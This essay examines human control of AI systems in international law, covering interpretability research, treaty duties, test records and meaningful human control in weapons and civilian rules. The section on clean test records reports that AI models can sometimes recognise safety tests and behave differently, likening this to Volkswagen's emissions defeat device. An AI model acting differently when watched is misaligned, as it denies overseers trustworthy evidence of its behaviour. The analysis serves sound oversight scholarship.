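# Human Control of AI Without Understanding Its Mechanics: Oversight Duties in International Treaties

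## Why AI systems are not understood, and what a treaty can require

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can direct, correct or stop an AI system. Laws and international agreements require such control in several fields, including data protection and road traffic. Governments have discussed similar duties for weapons and for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. These duties are difficult to meet because the engineers who build AI systems cannot fully explain why a system produced a given output, and the officials, soldiers and doctors who use it usually know less than the engineers do. Whether people can control such a system depends partly on what they do not know about it, and partly on what a treaty can oblige a state to do.

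### Written programs and trained networks

A conventional computer program consists of instructions that a person wrote. If a bank's program refuses every loan applicant whose income falls below a set figure, a programmer wrote that rule, and anyone who can read code can find it. Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose developers write only the network's layout and the procedure that trains it.

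The layout is a stack of layers made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a stored number (a parameter), adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. At first the parameters are random and the output is nonsense. In rough outline, the procedure for training a language model feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network predicts the next word. The procedure measures the prediction's error, called the loss. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the loss, and shifts each one a little in that direction. After a vast number of repetitions the predictions become good, and the developers end up with a file of billions of numbers.

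No person chose any of these numbers, and none of them can be read as a reason. A network that learned from a bank's past decisions may also refuse applicants with low incomes, but the refusal results from millions of multiplications, and no line of code contains the rule. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller adds in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) that such a network reproduces any bias in those past decisions. Some kinds of training give developers even less control. In reinforcement learning, they give the system a goal, such as winning a game of Go, but don't judge its individual moves.

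According to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 post by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron does simple arithmetic, but they do not know why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see. It is therefore hard to diagnose and repair failures, or to certify that a system is safe, which is what a regulator would most like to do.

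### Opacity in practice and in principle

Philosophers call this condition opacity. Under the standard definition, which Paul Humphreys gave in 2009 and Müller quotes, a process is opaque to a person at a time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning the facts that explain the result. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A system can be opaque to a patient and clear to its developer, or opaque this year and less so the next. Because the definition requires knowing all the relevant elements, almost any complicated machine is opaque to almost everyone, and so are other people. Opacity alone can therefore hardly be a reason to forbid a system. Müller remarks that society asks human decision-makers for justification only up to a point, and for far more of it in a courtroom than in most other places.

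Much opacity exists only in practice. A bank may know why its system turned down a credit card application and not tell the applicant, which Müller calls shallow opacity. Wood and Rebera (2026) describe other obstacles in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. The user may lack the technical skill to examine the system. An expert may have the skill, but the system may have more connections than anyone could inspect. Developers may also replace a model within weeks, before a full review is finished.

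A system is opaque in principle when no human could come to know the relevant facts about it, even with the best efforts. Müller calls this deep opacity. Wood and Rebera give several possible causes: mathematics that nobody has yet worked out, internal layers whose meaning people cannot identify, and systems that rewrite their own programs while running. A law can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and it can require user training or a longer review before release, but it cannot require people to know facts that no one can discover.

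Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. They base the stronger claim on the fact that the network has set part of its own program, so people may not know which parts came from the design and which from the data. That reason seems insufficient. Biologists have learned to read stretches of genomes that nobody wrote, so a structure that arose without human oversight is not necessarily impossible to decipher. Whether neural networks can be deciphered is largely an empirical question, and researchers were debating it somewhat heatedly in the autumn of 2026.

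### Interpretability research in late 2026

Interpretability researchers seek mechanistic understanding, which is knowledge of the internal steps by which a system turns an input into an output. The obvious starting point is to study single neurons by running many texts or images through the network and seeing which ones activate each neuron. For years this method worked poorly. One well-known neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. If that is right, researchers must first separate the concepts, usually by training a second model that approximates the network, and then study the second model instead.

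*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that the field misread its own evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier helped find some of the canonical examples of tangled neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The new essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures had grown out of a single idea. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis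 and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as features, which researchers extract with a second model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. It contributed the same word both times, "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

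Sceptics make a strong case that researchers are still far from understanding AI models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at less than 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer.

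An overseer with a perfect label for every neuron in a large model could face hundreds of thousands of labels per word. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any one step. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested this on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons a model must keep, for each word or piece of a word, to hold the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally have to do with that fact.

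Researchers can also see explanations where none exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper cites reports that several common interpretability methods give plausible accounts of networks whose parameters are still random, and that have therefore learned nothing. An interpretability report in a regulator's file would need to be checked for this kind of error before anyone relied on it.

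Partial knowledge is already useful, though. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than detectors trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model. Another result is relevant to rules on dangerous capabilities. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, but most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared only to hide it.

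The two best-known corporate interpretability teams have meanwhile adopted less ambitious goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a complete account of the mechanisms to safety work that produces benefits within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasoning is partly that people now monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, and newer models can solve more problems without writing the reasoning down.

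If a treaty made control depend on full mechanistic understanding, no state could meet that condition for today's frontier systems. But the treaty could be out of date within a few years if it assumed that AI systems will always be opaque.

### How international law creates duties

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. After negotiators adopt a text, states sign it, but signing usually does not yet commit them to its duties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, a signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state accepts the duties later by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. Even then, the treaty is not binding until it enters into force, on conditions set out in its text. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, for example, requires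 five ratifications, including at least three by the organisation's own members, followed by a waiting period of about three months. It then binds only the states that have joined it.

Declarations, guidelines and most resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly are not legally binding, though they can shape later law, and a government that ignores them may face political consequences. A European Union regulation binds more strongly than most treaties because it applies directly in every member state, to companies as well as governments, and national courts enforce it.

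How states decide on a treaty affects its wording. Many diplomatic forums work by consensus, meaning a text passes if no state formally objects. One government can therefore block a clause or hold out until the others soften it.

Lawyers also distinguish duties of conduct from duties of result. A duty of conduct requires a proper effort. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide is of this kind. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but does not break the duty merely because the genocide happens anyway. A duty of result requires the outcome itself, as when the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its parties to destroy their stockpiles. The verb in a clause does not always show which kind of duty it creates. Clauses on human oversight often use "ensure", which can create a duty of conduct even though it sounds like a promise of results.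 In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read a state's responsibility "to ensure" that mining contractors follow the rules as a duty to make its best efforts.

No state can honestly promise that an opaque network will never make a grave error, because nobody can tell from its parameters what it will do in an untested situation. A state can promise to test systems, train the people who supervise them and investigate accidents, but a government may perform these duties of conduct only for show. Drafters can also write a duty of result that covers how people control the machine, for instance that no weapon fires without an officer's approval. A state can ensure this, and an inspector might be able to check it, even though the network remains opaque, but the officer may still approve everything.

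### Who does the overseeing

Human oversight is supervision of a system by people who can review or override its outputs, or stop the system. The overseer is the person who does this while the system is in use. Institutional oversight is supervision by bodies such as regulators, auditors and review boards. When a hospital uses AI to read X-rays, the radiologist who checks each result is the overseer, and the agency that approved the product exercises institutional oversight. The radiologist may have a minute for each image, while the agency sees no individual patients but has months and can demand test data from the manufacturer.

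An overseer is in the loop if they must act before each decision takes effect, and on the loop if they watch while the system proceeds and can intervene. Wood and Rebera give the example of a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard must decide how to respond, the guard can check the video, see that there is no weapon and do nothing. If the same software is in a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, it may attack the person, especially when the weapon is out of range of its operator's connection. They caution that neither position guarantees control, since in high-frequency trading, for example, no human is fast enough to step in.

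### The instruments and their force

The texts that bear on human control differ widely in legal force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, has been in force since 1985, but a 2018 protocol adding rights concerning automated decisions has its own ratification threshold. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, whose duties take effect in stages, are binding regulations. The road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 are in force and require a driver who can control the vehicle. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict binds states that use them, and states have discussed a dedicated text under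 the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which calls for human oversight, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI are not binding.

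## How much understanding control requires

A state that accepts a duty of human control has to decide what the people in control must know about the system. "Understanding" an AI system can mean at least four things, and a person can have one kind of understanding without the others.

### Four kinds of understanding

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Mechanistic understanding of such a model means knowing the steps from a patient's record to a risk score. Understanding its function means knowing what the score predicts, how often it is right and for which patients it fails. Understanding its effects means knowing what will happen when a particular hospital acts on the scores. A doctor may also want to know which facts about a patient produced a particular score, and whether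 they are good grounds for sending that patient home.

One of the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved them. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients could have lost the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers noticed the pattern because the model consisted of rules they could read. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned.

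Functional understanding means knowing what a system does and what effects it has, and people can gain it by testing and observation alone. Mechanism and reasons are easier to confuse with each other. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins 2019) separates them with the example of a child who hits her brother. If she explains that she raised her right arm and moved it forward quickly, she has only described how it happened. Saying that he took her favourite toy gives a reason, and her parents can judge whether it was a good one. A complete description of a network's arithmetic would likewise explain how the network produced an output without giving a reason that people could judge.

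### From control to mechanism

The argument for demanding mechanistic understanding has three premises. To control a system is to steer it towards one's own ends. Steering requires knowing what an intervention will do, since a person who turns a wheel without knowing where the car will go is not steering. Nobody can know what an intervention will do without knowing the mechanism through which it works. If all three premises are true, nobody controls today's large neural networks.

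The claim that control requires understanding the mechanism is the weak step, because it has many apparent counterexamples. Most drivers cannot explain what happens inside an engine, but they can control a car because they know what the pedals do and that braking takes longer on a wet road. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without a settled explanation of why it stabilizes mood. They know the safe range of doses, measure the level in the patient's blood and watch for damage to the kidneys and thyroid.

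A government minister cannot know what thousands of civil servants are thinking, but can give them instructions, demand reports and replace them. Similarly, Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that it can be rational to trust a scientist even though irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how the scientist classifies things.

Defenders of the argument can reply that each of these people relies on something that users of AI lack. Drivers benefit from a century of experience, standard pedals and engineers who do know the mechanism. Their knowledge can also go out of date when the mechanism changes. Drivers were once taught to pump the brake pedal on ice, which is bad advice for a car with anti-lock brakes. Doctors benefit from the fact that a drug is the same molecule every year and human bodies resemble one another. Even so, thalidomide, a sedative that adults seemed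 to tolerate well, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, because the record doctors relied on did not cover pregnancy.

A minister relies on sharing a human psychology with officials. An official told to shorten a waiting list will usually understand that deleting names does not count. Salaries, dismissal and prison also work mainly because officials care about them. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that law and AI alignment face the same problem of getting a delegated task done as intended, but they caution that legal concepts such as intent do not necessarily suit AI systems.

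The reply is right about these differences, but they do not show that people need to know the mechanism. The driver, the doctor and the minister all have evidence that what worked before will work next time, and they got it without knowing the mechanism. A more defensible claim is that people need either knowledge of the mechanism or a record from conditions close enough to those of use. A system that has read the same kind of X-ray from the same scanner for years may have such a record. An AI agent that was released last month and takes on open-ended tasks does not, and knowledge of the mechanism would be most valuable in such cases.

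Wood and Rebera defend a similar position for soldiers. They argue that commanders can responsibly use an opaque system if they have a minimal grasp of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how severe those mistakes would be. Commanders without that grasp should not deploy the system, and those with only a little should restrict where and for how long it operates. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can tell from subtle cues what the animal is about to do. The comparison is least convincing about how long an operator has to learn those cues, since a handler may work with one dog for years, far longer than many AI models stay in use.

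### Reliability or explanation

Some philosophers take the lithium example further and hold that only a good record should matter. Alex John London made the best-known case for this in 2019. According to *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), London argues that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, so there is no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. He also argues that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one harms patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. The history of medicine gives this argument considerable support. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, based on a theory of how the disease spreads. Clinical trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after smaller operations.

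Reliability in this debate often means more than a good test score. According to Buijsman, Durán and Jongsma also require that experts have grounds to think the output indicates anything. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this requirement even if it did well on its test data. Buijsman also discusses the philosopher Krishnan, who says auditors can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without looking inside the model.

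Robbins takes a more mixed view, arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, regardless of who or what makes it. Software that flags a card payment as suspicious doesn't need to give reasons, because the customer then confirms or denies the payment. Robbins also cites software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. A general rule requiring explanations would have kept it out of use. Robbins says this software cannot cause harm, since operators without it would have missed the same cases, but that is true only if operators listen just as carefully when they have the software.

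Robbins would rule out machine learning altogether for decisions that do need reasons, such as refusing a loan. A person would have to check the system's considerations against a list of acceptable ones, and Robbins argues that anyone with such a list can write an ordinary program instead. This seems too simple, because a loan officer may know that skin colour is an unacceptable ground and debt an acceptable one without knowing how much weight each kind of debt deserves. Training on data can supply those weights.

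Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people do not usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. When the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or income, simple models tend to predict about as well as complex ones. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance, and readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data. Buijsman likewise notes that empirical studies have found no clear trade-off.

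Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the formula secret. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Having more inputs also makes errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, almost three in four COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

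A common compromise is to keep the opaque model and train a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that if the two models agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong. Even an explanation that matches the output can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may have relied only on factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can improve users' functional understanding and the joint accuracy of doctors and AI. However, experiments on whether explanations help overseers have had mostly disappointing results.

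Rudin's evidence is strong for bail, credit and similar decisions, which are also typical concerns of human rights law. It does not extend to frontier language models, because nobody has a simple, interpretable substitute for them. A treaty could reasonably require an interpretable model wherever it predicts about as well as an opaque one, but it would need a different standard for other cases.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

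People can have a legitimate complaint against a highly accurate system. Müller notes that people who ask why a system decided against them want a justification, and that an account of the causes is not enough. The system's track record cannot replace that justification. In Robbins's example, the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, and the surgeon's skill does not make that a good decision.

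Buijsman collects several arguments that people are owed reasons however accurate the AI is. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, because people need to know how a system of rules treats them to plan around the rules and challenge mistakes. Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if its holders can account for it. Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that physicians who cannot explain their decisions give less effective and less respectful care, even if the AI is reliable. Chan would allow opaque systems only for patients in desperate situations, or where the physician can independently confirm the result.

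The lithium example is weaker against these arguments. A doctor who cannot say how lithium acts on the brain can still explain the prescription by telling the patient which symptoms led to the diagnosis, what the trials found and what the alternatives are. A doctor who can only report that the computer recommended lithium can explain much less.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people who cannot tell why a system acted will see even its accurate decisions as arbitrary. This claim is about public acceptance and does not by itself prove that anyone is owed an explanation, but a government that ignored it could expect resistance. Where nobody can explain individual outputs, Abiri proposes substitutes: published principles for the whole system, short plain-language letters when a decision has serious consequences, and a reliable way to have decisions reviewed. *Explanation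 and the Right to Explanation*, by contrast, argues that what people want from explanations is difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes.

Buijsman proposes to satisfy both camps by requiring an explanation of the final decision while letting the AI remain opaque. At one health insurer, an AI system screens claims and pays those with a high enough score. The rest go to employees, who examine them without the AI's help, so that a person can explain every refusal. In another design, a system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run instead of giving a diagnosis, and doctors then use the test results to explain their diagnosis.

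The insurer can approve claims automatically because people don't contest a decision to pay them. This design would not work for donor organs, since giving an organ to one patient means denying it to another. It would also not work for weapons, since approving their use is the decision that most needs reasons.

### What a clean test record can show

If a record can take the place of knowledge of the mechanism, it matters how long the record must be. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases and testers run n independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

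(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials, and if a single trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. Even a system that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is also not especially safe for a system that makes a million decisions a day, since it would fail about 100 times daily.

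The trials must also be independent. If a hospital AI's failures depend on the make of scanner, testers may learn little more from 30,000 images from 30 hospitals than from 30 independent trials, which would put the bound near 10%.

A more serious problem is that a system may be used in situations that testing did not cover. If these make up a share q of all cases, the trials put no limit on how often the system fails in them, so after n clean trials, the bound on the overall failure rate is roughly 3/n + q. If 1% of cases fall outside the tested range, even a billion clean trials cannot bring the bound below 1%. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway, an error that no number of daytime drives would have revealed.

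The bound does not hold if a system behaves differently during testing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the standard emissions test and only then fully switched on the exhaust controls. Repeating the test would only have produced more good results. Current AI models can sometimes recognise safety tests too, as Kolt and colleagues note. If a system recognises nine trials in ten and behaves well in all of those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials count as evidence, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every trial, the record provides no evidence about its behaviour in use. Testers cannot tell from the results alone how many trials the system recognised.

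An engineer who could read the system's internal steps might find the part that detects when it is being tested. Observing a system outside the test can also expose deception, as researchers first did with Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the open road. But this method is hard to apply to AI systems whose worst failures nobody would want to provoke in real use.

### Checking the result itself

Sometimes people need neither a long record nor knowledge of the mechanism, because they can check the output directly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step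 of a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally checks the steps because there are so many.

No person has followed every step of this proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The 22 November draft of a 265-page guide by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein still left thirteen hypotheses unproved. Even so, mathematicians know that the proof is correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed Lean's own checker and that a second, independently written checker also found no errors. Nobody had to understand how Claude works to check the proof, because the checkers would have rejected a false step from any author.

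People still have to trust the programs that check proofs. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman called belief in results verified in Lean "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), which came out a week before the proof. But many people can test this authority themselves. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

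All of this depends on an exact statement of what counts as correct. If the theorem a computer checks doesn't match that statement, the computer may verify the wrong thing. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already had a statement that experts had carefully vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warned readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. According to a passage from that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not even state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise,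 but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have believed that the conjecture was settled.

Few of the outcomes that treaties aim for can be stated this exactly. Engineers can specify that an insulin pump must never exceed a maximum dose, and can prove that a simple controller enforces the limit even when an opaque network proposes the doses. They can do something similar for a weapon that must not fire outside a set area, as long as its navigation works. But nobody has defined "civilian", "unfair refusal" or "proportionate attack" precisely enough for a computer to check, so a proof could cover the limits placed on a system that makes these judgements, but not the judgements it makes within those limits.

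## What makes human control meaningful

Someone who understands an AI system well may still have no control over it, because they lack the time, the authority or a working off switch. Meaningful human control is control that is good enough to serve its purpose, not just the presence of a person. Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats disagree about what it requires.

### From weapons to AI in general

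In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the laws of war. Article 36, a campaign group named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, noticed the mismatch. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters of its mission, so a bare promise of human control rules out very little. The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which would require that the people behind an attack have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, that a person start the attack by a positive action,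 and that those responsible answer for the outcome.

Diplomats took up the phrase quickly. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* quotes the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns, who told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* asked governments what such control would consist of. Meaningful control became a major theme of their first expert meeting in May 2014. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, five European states at that meeting strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks.

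UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that others were already dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without them, it is unclear whether people must control the weapon, its critical functions or the attack. The difference matters for a missile that nobody can recall after launch, since a commander may control the attack without controlling the missile in flight. By 2018 there were many more wordings. A table of them in Kakko (2022), *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, lists four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns, which can be combined into 192 different phrases.

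Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, based the case for meaningful human control on two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. They wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to define the control they want. As a start, they proposed predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Their transparency requirement was stricter than those in most later accounts. They thought users should be able to query a system about the goals or reasoning behind its actions, but developers of large neural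 networks cannot yet guarantee a true answer.

The term "meaningful human control" has since spread to many other fields (Veluwenkamp, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, 2022). Civilian rules often express the same idea in different words. Britain's data protection regulator insists that human input be "meaningful" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026), and the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively".

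### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their theory of control on the debate on free will. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a person with agoraphobia who sees someone in the street who needs help may accept that they ought to go out but be unable to, because the process behind their behaviour does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

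Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were near the target, and relies on a sensor system to find out. The system tracks the facts if two statements are true:

- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, it would not report any.

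Both must hold with reasonable reliability, even in situations that have never come up. The weapon must also not fire when the system reports children, or the commander's reason has no effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

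Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. This person need not be present when something goes wrong, because responsibility can come from an earlier decision, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Nobody then meets the whole condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though no one meant any harm.

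Tracing therefore requires functional but not mechanistic understanding, along with an awareness of one's own responsibility. This can still be demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. The phrase "in a position to understand" weakens the condition because, read literally, it covers a general who has the manual but hasn't read it.

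Tracking is a property of the system, so it does not directly require anyone to understand how the system works. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to hold "demonstrably and verifiably", so someone must be able to show that it does. If the wolves in the test photographs also stand in snow, the classifier will get a perfect score. Testers will find the flaw only if they think to try a husky in snow or learn from the network's internal steps that it relies on the background. Mechanistic understanding is therefore one way to establish that people have control, although it is not part of that control.

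A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and the weapon does exactly what the commander wants, the attack is a crime even though it is under meaningful human control. A treaty on human control could supplement the rules that protect civilians but not replace them.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions under which a person who supervises a system actually reduces its risks.

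- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot this may take a stop button, and for software that rates university applicants it may be enough to disregard the rating. A broken button, or an objection that colleagues ignore by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and what would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
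- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who overrides admissions software whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet the other conditions and still make matters worse.

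Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. They consider human oversight effective when the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and working arrangements can affect them in unexpected ways. If overseers must file a report whenever they override the system, they may become more careful, or they may let doubtful outputs through to avoid the report. A recruiter who must also monitor the hiring software for unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

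Epistemic access requires an overseer to know what a system is doing now, whereas a designer can meet the tracing condition months in advance by knowing what the system can generally do. The two accounts also treat motives differently, since the commander who orders the unlawful attack controls the weapon but is hardly an effective overseer of it.

### Approving and intervening

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) restates the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop in terms of cause and effect. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them. It is corrective if the process runs by default and the person can prevent or change the result. On one well-known scale of automation, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. If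 the human doesn't respond, the suggestion is therefore carried out at level 6 but not at level 5.

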